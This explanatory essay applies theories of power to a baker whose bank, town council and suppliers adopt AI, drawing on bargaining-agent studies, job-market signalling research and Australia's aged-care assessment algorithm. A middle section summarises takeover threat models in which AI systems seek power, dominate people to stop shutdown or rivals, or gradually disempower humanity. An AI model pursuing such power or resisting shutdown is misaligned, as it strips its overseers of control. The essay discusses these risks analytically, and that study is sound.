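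Weights could fix this, but they have to come from somewhere else. Lukes speaks of the ability to bring about "significant" effects, which leaves open who decides what is significant. If Ana sets the weights by what she cares about, the total will improve when she stops caring about planning rules, even though she has gained no power. Weights are unnecessary only when someone keeps everything she had and gains something extra, as Ana would have if she had kept the loan officer and the panel and acquired the assistant as well.

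Powers also can't be added together the way they are in the table. Morriss observes that a person may have enough money to buy one man's car or another's but not both. Ana could likewise use her free month to open a second shop or to pursue her dispute with the supplier, and a list that credits her with both overstates what she can do. Morriss uses this point to support power-to, since it is even harder to say how much power the buyer has over each seller. But it also means an accurate account would list combinations of outcomes, which makes the weighting harder.

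Part of what has happened doesn't appear on Ana's list. If the bank can now get her to hold back cash by adjusting a formula, that outcome belongs on the bank's list. Her own list may be no shorter as long as the bank hasn't used this power. So even if power-over is a kind of power-to, measuring each person's power-to in isolation wouldn't necessarily reveal who has power over that person. To find that out, someone has to compare the lists and look for outcomes on one that consist of another person's conduct.

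### Whose compliance Ana needs

Pansardi's view suggests asking instead who has to go along with each of Ana's new abilities. For the accounts, very few people do. The AI provider has to keep selling her the service, and the tax office has to accept the result. The order-taking program needs customers who will use it, and a loan application needs a bank. A lease needs a landlord's signature, and is worth signing only if a court would enforce it against both Ana and the landlord.

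The assistant produces a good document in every case on this list, but how much of the desired outcome the document provides varies. Finished accounts give Ana most of what she wanted, while a drafted lease still leaves her without a second shop. So the claim that AI has given her "the power to lease a second shop" is true only if the landlord's agreement was never the obstacle, whereas the claim that it has given her "the power to draft a lease" is true either way. Morriss could accept all of this as a description of Ana's circumstances. Making these distinctions doesn't require Pansardi's definition, although her definition makes them harder to forget.

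Zheng bases an account of power from below on the fact that people whose compliance is necessary can withhold it. In one of her examples, the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass, while still enslaved, fought a slaveholder named Covey. Covey ordered another enslaved man to help subdue Douglass, but the man refused, and Covey never again touched Douglass in anger. In the other example, a 35-day shutdown of the US government ended within hours of ten air traffic controllers calling in sick, which was enough because few people could do their job.

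Ana's list is now shorter in one way and longer in another. She used to need an accountant's help in a bad year, or a lawyer's for a difficult clause, and either could have turned her down. Now she mostly doesn't need them, but she needs the provider for nearly everything. The bank's list has changed too. It once depended on officers to make or refuse loans, and they could bend a rule for a baker they knew or object to a policy they thought unfair. The bank never needed Ana's agreement, and with the software in place it needs fewer other people to agree with it.

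## Bargaining and competing with others when everyone has AI

Ana's landlord, her flour supplier, her bank and the bakery across the street have AI assistants too. What she can get done herself is different from how much she can influence them, and Keith Dowding has separate terms for the two.

Dowding uses *outcome power* to mean an actor's ability to produce outcomes, alone or with others. *Social power* is the narrower ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" in order to bring about outcomes. Pansardi traces the distinction to Dowding's 1991 and 1996 books, and treats the terms as his labels for power-to and power-over. Social power is close to power-over but not identical, because a person can have power over someone by accident, while social power has to be deliberate. Abizadeh uses "social power" more broadly.

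In an interview with New Philosopher magazine, Dowding, like Morriss, counts power over people as a kind of power-to. He lists the resources that make it possible, including four from the game theorist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives such as threats and offers, and unconditional incentives such as a tax on salt. Dowding adds reputation. Ana uses a conditional incentive when she tells her flour supplier that she will sue unless deliveries start arriving on time.

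### Incentives that nobody meant to change

Ana's bank is a hard case for Dowding's definition of social power. Its credit system leads her to keep spare cash in reserve. Social power is an ability, so the bank has it over her if somebody there could raise the weight the system gives to reserves in order to make bakers save more, even if nobody ever has. But if the system derived that weight from past defaults, and nobody at the bank knows the weight exists, then nobody there can use it to steer Ana, even though her incentives have changed just as much.

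Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, think that a definition with this result leaves out too much. An official who follows the usual procedure can affect people in ways he didn't foresee, and an investor can put strangers out of work without knowing who they are. They see no reason to stop calling this power just because the person doesn't know about the effects or whom they reach. Their objection seems even stronger for automated systems. On Dowding's definition, a bank could reduce its social power over borrowers by buying software that its staff don't understand, even if the software kept changing what the borrowers did.

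In the interview, Dowding agrees that privilege reproduces itself, but he wants to distinguish people who act to preserve it from an "invisible hand" that preserves it without anyone intending it, because the two require different remedies. A regulator could order the bank to stop if it had set the weight on reserves to attract deposits. But if nobody chose the weight, an order against manipulating borrowers would change nothing, and somebody would first have to study what the system does to borrowers.

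Dowding, in *Why should we care about the definition of power?*, also recommends keeping definitions as free of moral judgment as possible, so that moral disagreements come into the open. Lukes and Haglund doubt that any definition of power can be neutral. They think Dowding's definition takes inequality out of politics, especially when he attributes some people's advantages to luck. Ana can leave this dispute unsettled and still count the bank's unintended effect on her as power-over, while keeping "social power" for effects that somebody could bring about on purpose.

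### A contest in which both sides get stronger

Even deliberate power over someone can stand still while abilities grow, because the force of a threat depends on what the other side can do about it. Suppose late deliveries have cost Ana $10,000 in sales, and she threatens to sue her supplier for that amount. Economists often model lawsuits, lobbying and similar contests with a simple formula, in which side A has strength a and side B has strength b:

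P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

Suppose Ana's legal strength is 1 and the supplier's, with its regular law firm, is 4. She would win 20% of the time, so a lawsuit would cost the supplier $2,000 on average, leaving out legal fees. Her threat to sue therefore gives the supplier a reason to spend up to $2,000 to keep her out of court. That is roughly how much social power she has in this dispute before both sides get AI.

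| What AI does | Ana's strength | Supplier's strength | Ana's chance of winning | Average cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 4 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Multiplies both by ten | 10 | 40 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Multiplies Ana's by ten and the supplier's by twenty | 10 | 80 | 11% | $1,100 |
| Adds ten to both | 11 | 14 | 44% | $4,400 |
| Makes them equal | 40 | 40 | 50% | $5,000 |

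With AI, Ana can do at least ten times as much legal work as before. Her outcome power has grown for anything she can finish at her desk, such as a claim that documents every late delivery. But if AI multiplies both her strength and the supplier's by ten, her threat has the same force as before. If the supplier's strength grows twice as much as hers, her threat has little more than half its previous force.

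Ana's chance depends only on the ratio between the two strengths, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by a gives 1/(1 + b/a). If AI multiplies her strength by m and the supplier's by n, her chance improves only if m is greater than n.

If an assistant adds ten units of strength for anyone who uses it, instead of multiplying the strength they already have, Ana's chance rises to 44%, because ten units matter much more to her than to a company that already had a law firm. So whether AI helps the weaker side depends partly on whether it replaces the skills and money people already have or makes them more productive.

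Hobbes said that equal powers cancel, which fits the case where AI makes the two sides equal and neither can count on winning. But he measured power by the difference between the two sides' strengths, while the formula uses their ratio. When AI multiplies both strengths by ten, the supplier's lead grows from 3 to 30, so the supplier gains a lot of power by Hobbes's measure even though Ana's odds stay the same. His measure might fit an auction better than a lawsuit, because the higher bidder always wins an auction.

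### The superintelligent lawyer

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, describes a contest like Ana's in *The Future is for Everyone*, the company's August 2026 essay on how to distribute "superintelligence" (AI beyond human capacity). If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

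We can add the merits of a case to the formula by multiplying each side's strength by how good its case is. Suppose Ana's case is three times as good as the supplier's. Against a law firm four times as strong as she is, she wins 3/(3 + 4), or 43% of the time. If AI gives both sides equally good lawyers, she wins 75% of the time, and only the merits affect the odds. If AI instead makes both sides' lawyers ten times better, she still wins 43% of the time. If it makes hers ten times better and the supplier's twenty times better, she wins 27% of the time. Everyone has a superintelligent lawyer in all three AI scenarios, but Zuckerberg is right only about the one where the lawyers are equally good.

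There is some reason to expect AI to make the two sides more equal. In the Argentine trial, less educated people gained more from the same assistant than more educated people did. Also, once both lawyers have found every relevant precedent and every late delivery note, the supplier might gain almost nothing by paying for more computing.

But everyone with AI in that trial had the same model. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power to people who want it. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals partly because more computing power will get them "significantly more intelligence from the same models". The same is probably true of a supplier with a large legal budget. The thought experiment works only if extra computing power makes little difference in court, and Zuckerberg gives no argument for that.

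Zuckerberg reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business, where his case is somewhat better. If every bakery in town improves, none may gain on the others, but their customers get better bread. A better-equipped attacker may still find nothing to attack once AI has removed most of the security flaws from everyone's software. His case is weaker for a lawsuit over $10,000, because whatever Ana gains, the supplier loses.

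### AI agents that bargain for people

Researchers have started to measure what happens when people bargain through unequal AI agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale price, the buyer's agent had a budget, and every model played both roles. To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, they compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal no matter which models took part. Compared with negotiations between two strong agents, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent took in 9.5% less on average. These models are now old, but the losses came from the gap between the two agents, and such gaps can remain as models improve.

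Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar effect with people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from one of them. In two of the others, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

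Employees made about two more deals when using Opus than when using Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic warns that the estimates of these price differences may be somewhat high, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

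People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. They could also compare results from all four markets. Ana could never do that, so if her agent overpays for flour, she will see only a price that looks reasonable.

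Another experiment suggests that the person giving the instructions matters more than the model. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota for between $18,000 and $22,000. Everyone had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results varied at least as much as when people haggled directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. Better models made little difference. The researchers call skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality.

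In Project Deal, by contrast, employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better than the others. The studies' designs may explain the different results. Anthropic turned each employee's short interview into instructions, which probably evened out differences in how well people could write them. It also compared its leading model with its smallest. Ana's supplier may have both a better model and someone whose job is to write its instructions, which could put her at a disadvantage.

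A better agent can't supply every strength that matters in bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, found that the more capable of two models from the same family took more of the gains, mainly by holding out longer. Between models from different companies, capability alone didn't decide who did better. Differences in patience shifted the split by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 17 for differences in capability within a family. If Ana needs flour by Friday and the supplier has plenty of other customers, her assistant can't make her able to wait.

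Still, bargaining often involves more than dividing a fixed sum. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of strangers negotiated an agreement online. An AI system then asked each person what they wanted and suggested changes that would suit both, which they could accept or reject. This improved the outcomes. Ana and her flour supplier might find such a change if she could take deliveries on Tuesdays, when its vans are half empty. Both would have more outcome power, and neither would have gained social power over the other. The contest formula can't represent this, because it allows only a winner and a loser.

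*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents. One is to give everyone a basic agent, which would narrow the gap in the same way as adding ten units to both sides. The other is a system of credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. This would help Ana when she buys a used oven from a stranger, but not when she bargains with her landlord, because she can't exchange him for one with a weaker agent. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. For example, if customers' agents looked at every bakery's own website, Ana's position in the delivery app's listings would matter less.

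### Applications that no longer set anyone apart

Many applicants compete for each job, and AI has already changed how one such market works. Employers used to learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored cover letter, even if they had no use for the letter itself. Economists call such a letter a signal. If capable workers find it easier to write a good letter, it helps employers identify them. Once AI makes writing a good letter easy for everyone, employers learn less from it.

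Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job, and compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before the release, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for about $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. From the spring of 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15.

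Over the same period, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. The increase in applications explains nearly all of that fall, since 29 is 46% of 63. Galdin and Silbert couldn't see who used AI outside the website, so part of the increase may have had other causes. A typical applicant could now send a better-tailored application in less time, but with less than half the earlier chance of getting the job.

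To isolate the effect of losing the signal, they modeled the earlier market and simulated it without written applications. The simulated employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. In Zuckerberg's courtroom, a case is decided only on its merits when the lawyers are equally good, but equally good letters make applicants' merits harder to judge, because employers had judged them partly by the differences between letters.

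*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a job website that gave some of its paying members an AI tool for writing applications in April 2023. Members with the tool sent more closely tailored letters, and employers contacted them about 5% more often, though that estimate didn't hold up under stricter checks. Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so workers who kept writing their own letters lost some of their influence on employers.

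Employers put more weight on work histories instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger, and employers filled about the same share of jobs as before. Dowding counts reputation as a resource for social power, but workers can't build it quickly with an AI assistant, and newcomers have none. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of workers applied for at least one job before anyone on the website had hired them. AI can help these newcomers write as well as people with years of good reviews, but it has also made good writing less useful for getting a first job.

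## What people lose when decisions pass to machines

A freelancer applying for a coding job can still try to persuade an employer, but Ana has nobody to persuade about her credit limit, and the panel that voted on planning rules no longer meets. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things people could lose if AI systems gained power, and Ana's position looks different under each.

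*Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power-over, whether or not anyone uses it. Bales uses Allen's example of a basketball coach to show that power-over alone isn't enough for domination, since the players accept the coach's authority and benefit from it. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter and to form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

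The bank may dominate Ana if it can steer her spending without having to consider her interests. So far, AI has done the opposite of incapacitating her by giving her free time. Disenfranchisement is harder to apply to one baker, because Bales defines it for humanity as a whole. If the mayor had abolished the panel and written the planning rules himself, Ana would have lost the same vote, but a human would still be deciding. So a person can lose all her influence without any disenfranchisement in Bales's sense.

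### Why AI's gain need not be a human loss

Bales points out that we can conclude that humans must lose power when AI systems gain it only if we also assume that power has a *dual nature*: whenever one party gains power, another loses some. He avoids calling power "zero-sum" because that would require a common scale for the gains and losses, which Ana's list of outcomes also lacked.

Domination requires someone to dominate, but a person can have power-to, the ability to act, without having power over anyone else. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

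The power that people expect AI systems to seek is power-to. They usually base this expectation on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to pursue them. Money, for example, would help both a system that trades stocks and one that designs bridges. The argument that humans will therefore lose power has two premises: domination always has a victim, and AI systems will acquire power-to. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about power over others and the second is about power-to.

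Bales says at one point that power-over in general has a dual nature, but his own use of the coach suggests that only domination does. His claim about power-to also needs a qualification, because some abilities involve a loss for someone else, such as the flour supplier's ability to beat Ana in court. Whether an AI system's new abilities involve a loss for anyone therefore depends on which outcomes they can bring about.

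### What would make the argument work

One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would come to dominate people. Bales suggests that a system might seek power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival.

Both reasons apply only within a certain range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people, while a very strong one might not benefit from their work or need to fear their anger. Perhaps no system would fall in between. For either reason to apply, force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to invade them, and an AI system that attacked people might face retaliation from humans using other AI systems.

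A system that hired people at good wages would be a borderline case. Allen mentions a view that power over someone isn't domination if it benefits them, and these workers might benefit. But Bales thinks they would still be dominated if the system employed them only for its own ends, though the wages would partly offset the harm.

The other repair is to start from power-to and consider what AI systems would do to get or use it. They might take land or energy that people need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in. This repair doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because a system can use up what people need even if its goals don't involve getting anything from them.

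A system with modest goals would probably need only modest resources, though. Bales's argument for the worst outcomes therefore also needs some systems to have "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large areas. Advising on one stock trade within the next minute is a narrow goal, while making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, is a broad one. A system that pursued the broad goal hard enough would never have enough resources. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

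People could be disenfranchised even if they kept everything they needed. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a far larger civilisation. People might live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

Bales ends with ten claims that bear on how likely radical disempowerment is, including that AI systems will have broad goals and that force will work better than cooperation. They don't all have to be true, but the case for expecting disempowerment weakens as more of them turn out to be false. He considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

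### When people hand the decisions over

The council in Ana's town bought some software, and nothing seized power. Bales includes a willing handover among his ten claims, but he uses it to help explain how AI systems that already want power could get more of it. We can ask how far his three forms still apply if no system wants power.

AI systems with no motive to control anyone would be much less likely to dominate people, though the people who run the systems could still dominate others. Incapacitation would need some cause other than a system's endless pursuit of resources. The risk of disenfranchisement would remain almost unchanged, because disenfranchisement is defined only by the influence humans have lost, whether something took that influence or people gave it away.

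To say that a decision was handed over willingly, we also have to say who was willing. The council was willing, but Ana wasn't, and nobody asked her. She may have been able to vote in the election for the council that bought the software, which is a form of consent, but a much weaker one than agreeing to the purchase.

A handover is less serious if people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Ana's council, for example, hasn't permanently given up its decisions if it can cancel the contract in spring and call the panel back. But its right to cancel may be worth very little if its planners have all left by then and nobody else understands the rules.

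In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to do the work. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

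Disempowerment can occur in two degrees. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may stay rich or get richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is wealthy.

Suppose people spend $70 in a $100 economy, which is about the share of consumer spending in the United States. The economy then grows to $1,400, and people's spending doubles to $140. They can buy twice as much at the old prices, but they are disempowered in relative terms because they now direct only a tenth of what the economy produces. The loss can become absolute for anything in short supply. If AI companies spend part of the other $1,260 on land and electricity, and the prices of both triple, people with twice the money can afford only two thirds as much of either as before.

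Culture could follow the same pattern. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment involves both. Bales's Milky Way example is therefore relative disempowerment on a very large scale.

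Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out how societies react to technology. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters bargained for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues' account includes only feedback that makes things worse, and none that slows the process down. He also doubts that the loss would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

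Much of this criticism seems right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail, for example because a government with AI-run security forces could stop a protest before it began. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but people could resist and still lose. He himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

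### How often Ana's vote would matter

A town could also keep its panel but let software make most of the decisions. Ana's *decisiveness* is the probability that her choice changes the outcome. Without software, it is 50% if her two colleagues again vote as if by coin toss.

Now suppose the panel normally adopts the software's advice without a vote. It departs from the advice in 5% of cases, and only then do the three members vote. Ana's vote changes the outcome only if the panel departs from the advice and her colleagues then disagree:

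0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

Her decisiveness has fallen from 50% to 2.5%. If the panel considers 40 rules a year, she used to settle about 20 and now settles one. Her two colleagues have lost just as much, and nobody has necessarily gained what the three of them lost.

A panel that rarely overrides its software can still have considerable power, and to infer otherwise from the low override rate would repeat the exercise fallacy. Suppose the three members read every proposal and vote on whether to accept it, and each independently votes to reject 13.5% of proposals. At least two of the three will then reject a proposal about 5% of the time, so the panel overrides the software as often as before. But Ana's colleagues disagree with each other on about 23% of proposals, and her vote decides those.

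| How the panel works | Departs from the advice | Ana's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on everything, with no software | – | 50% |
| Votes on whether to accept each proposal | 5% | 23% |
| Adopts the advice, except in 5% of cases that it puts to a vote | 5% | 2.5% |
| Must always adopt the advice | 0% | 0% |

An auditor could not tell the second row from the third just by knowing that the panel overrode the software in 5% of cases. The auditor would also need to know whether the members could have voted on the other 95%.

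### Assessors who may not change the result

Australian law has put some officials in the last row of that table. The government pays for care in older people's homes through its Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*, a rules-based algorithm then sorts people into funding levels. A separate algorithm determines how urgently each person needs home support.

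Liao, who writes for the Aged Care Guide website, says that under early guidance, assessors would have been able to override the result, but that this option was removed before the tool went live in November 2025. Papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that assessors could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term programmes or a move into residential care. They were not to override it to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

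The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes a Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the official who signs the decision was for. Julia Atkinson, from the department, answered that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately describe the person. Assessors can also write comments, which help them plan the person's care but don't affect the funding level.

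The override rate for ongoing home support is therefore zero by law. Officials at the hearing couldn't say how often assessors had challenged a result. They said that people had requested about 800 internal reviews since November, and that the department had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. The 13% isn't an error rate for the algorithm, because most of the reviews were unfinished and people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result.

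Department officials told the hearing that they limited discretion because, under the old system, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Overall, assessors put 20% to 25% of people on the highest level of funding, but in some parts of the country the figure reached 60%. An older person had little protection from a strict assessor's judgment. A fixed rule gives her some, but it also removes the chance that a sympathetic assessor will notice something the form leaves out.

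But the evidence for the tool didn't settle whether it should make the final decision. In a review included in the department's papers, the consultancy Taylor Fry examined data from 22,002 trial assessments. The reviewers considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision, and said it was outside their remit to judge whether the system was good enough to do without one.

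The public reaction fits Jedlička's argument. After months of complaints, senators voted to restore the override (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). The government opposed the bill, but the minister then promised a form of human oversight for contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

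In October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found that the department had run the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he wanted a law letting officials replace a clinically inappropriate result. The government expects to open a review route in January 2027, but only for exceptional circumstances. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was still calling in late November for assessors to be able to override the algorithm.

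Negative feedback through senators, an ombudsman and citizens whose votes the government needs led to concessions, but a year after the change, assessors still could not raise anyone's level of home support. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of influence to weaken as governments come to depend less on people, so this case doesn't refute them.

Weisenberger (2026) reports in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* that algorithms now also judge the needs of people in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, and criticises the lack of accountability in both programmes.

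### Who holds the power

When the council's software writes a rule that Ana dislikes, she has to work out whose power she is subject to. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues roughly that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. Lazar uses "power over" more widely than Dahl did, to include directly making someone's life better or worse even if it doesn't change what that person does.

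An algorithm that follows fixed rules fails the test because it can't do otherwise. Lazar would therefore say that older Australians are really subject to the people who put the algorithm in place. Those people are hard to name, since officials told the Senate only that "government" had decided to use an algorithm and remove the override. But the government can change the rules, and that is enough for it to hold the power.

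The assessors still have some influence because they choose the answers entered into the tool. In Morriss's terms, though, they may affect a person's funding level without being able to effect, or bring about, the level they think is right. To do that, they would need to know how the answers produce the result, and the Ombudsman found that public information didn't explain this adequately. The department nevertheless held assessors responsible for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That is fair when an assessor has entered a wrong answer, but not when the answers are right and the result is still inappropriate.

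Lazar thinks a system may hold power itself, even if it isn't conscious or morally responsible, when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

That seems too quick, because effective control comes in degrees. An AI provider can't supervise every answer its model gives, but it can retrain the model or withdraw it. Ana's bank is in a similar position. Perhaps nobody there knows why the credit system gave her one limit and the bakery across the street another, so nobody chose that difference. But the bank chose to use the system and could put a loan officer back in charge tomorrow, so any power the system may have over Ana lasts only as long as the bank allows.

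It is also possible that nobody holds the power. Some theorists say that social structures, such as laws and markets, have power over people. Lazar prefers to use the word "power" only for agents and to describe the effects of structures on people in other terms. On his view, if a town settled its planning rules by coin toss, the tosses wouldn't subject Ana to anyone's power, but the councillors who could end the practice would still have power over her.

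Lazar also measures power by how strongly it affects a person (its degree), how much of that person's life it covers (its scope), and how many people are subject to it (its concentration). Ana might notice no difference in degree or scope when the bank's system replaced her loan officer, since both could refuse her the same loan. But the system's power is more concentrated. A harsh loan officer could hurt only the businesses that came to his desk, and Ana could ask to see someone else. One change to the system's settings can lower the limits of all two thousand businesses on the same night.

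## Abilities that depend on an AI provider

Ana has no say in the settings of her bank's credit system, and even the paperwork she does herself depends on an AI provider she doesn't control. The provider can raise its price, replace the model she is used to, or close her account. How much power this gives the provider over her depends on what alternatives she has.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea. He thought that calling a person or group "powerful" meant nothing unless the speaker said over whom, because someone may dominate one acquaintance and give in to another.

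### Power as the other party's dependence

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account any expense or other drawbacks. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder depends more on a loan agency if he wants the house more, and less if there are more other lenders. Emerson left it to experiments to determine how the two factors combine.

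The stronger party can demand things unrelated to what it supplies. Emerson points out that someone who depends on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into crime. Because Ana needs the assistant, she might accept a higher price, but she might also let the company train its models on her accounts.

A rough measure of Ana's dependence is how much more the provider could charge before she left. Suppose the assistant is worth $1,000 a month more to her, after paying for it, than doing the work by hand. The best rival is worth $800 a month by the same measure, and switching would take time worth $600 to her, or $50 a month spread over a year. She would accept a price increase of up to 1,000 − 800 + 50 = $250 a month.

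| | Assistant's worth | Rival's worth | Largest increase she would accept | What she would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000 | $800 | $250 | $750 |
| Only the assistant improves | $2,000 | $800 | $1,250 | $750 |
| Both double in worth | $2,000 | $1,600 | $450 | $1,550 |
| Both gain $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $250 | $1,750 |

When only the assistant improves, the improvement lets Ana do more but also gives the provider five times as much power over her. If the provider used all of that power, it would take the whole gain and leave her with the same $750 as before. The amount she can count on keeping depends on her alternatives. Her dependence grows unless they gain as many dollars in value as the assistant does, so it grows even if both double.

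A provider that charges everyone the same price couldn't take this much from Ana without losing customers who need the assistant less. But she has almost no power over the provider. If she pays $20 a month, it loses at most $20 a month when she leaves.

Emerson reported two experiments that measured power by how far people conformed to a group. As his theory predicts, people conformed more when they cared more about what the group offered, and less when other groups accepted them. Later sociologists had people trade with each other in laboratory networks. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared people who negotiated binding agreements with people who did things for each other without one. The researchers expected people with more alternative partners to exploit that advantage less when there was no agreement. The results supported their reasoning but only some of their specific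 predictions. Ana's subscription has written terms, so it is closer to negotiated exchange, where the researchers expected people to exploit their advantage more.

People don't always leave when they could. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, predicted that two people who need each other a lot, and about equally, will grow attached and stay together despite attractive alternatives. Three laboratory experiments supported this. Ana is unlikely to stay with her provider for that reason, because they are far from equally dependent on each other. But a list of available rivals may still overstate how many customers would switch.

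### Four ways out, and one that changes nothing

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker one then looks for relief. He imagined two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns. When a third child moves nearby and befriends only one of them, the one with the new friend needs the old playmate less, and the old playmate starts saying yes more often. Balance can return if the weaker child loses interest in playing, finds new friends, makes the stronger child value the friendship more, or joins forces with somebody. People who use AI can do all four, but some are much harder than others.

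Ana could want less from the assistant. For example, she might decide that one shop is enough and that she can take orders on paper. The provider would then have less power over her, but only because she had given up some of the power-to that the assistant brought her.

She could also find other suppliers by keeping a second subscription, running a model on her own computer, or staying in touch with her old accountant. Emerson expected borrowers who all depend on one lender to welcome a new lender. But an alternative is only useful if Ana can take her work to it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI, reports that people who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others, who had written very little of their code, worked just as fast because their team's shared instructions had made the AI use a structure they already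 knew. Ana can't write her own order-taking program, but she could ask for one with a layout any programmer would recognise.

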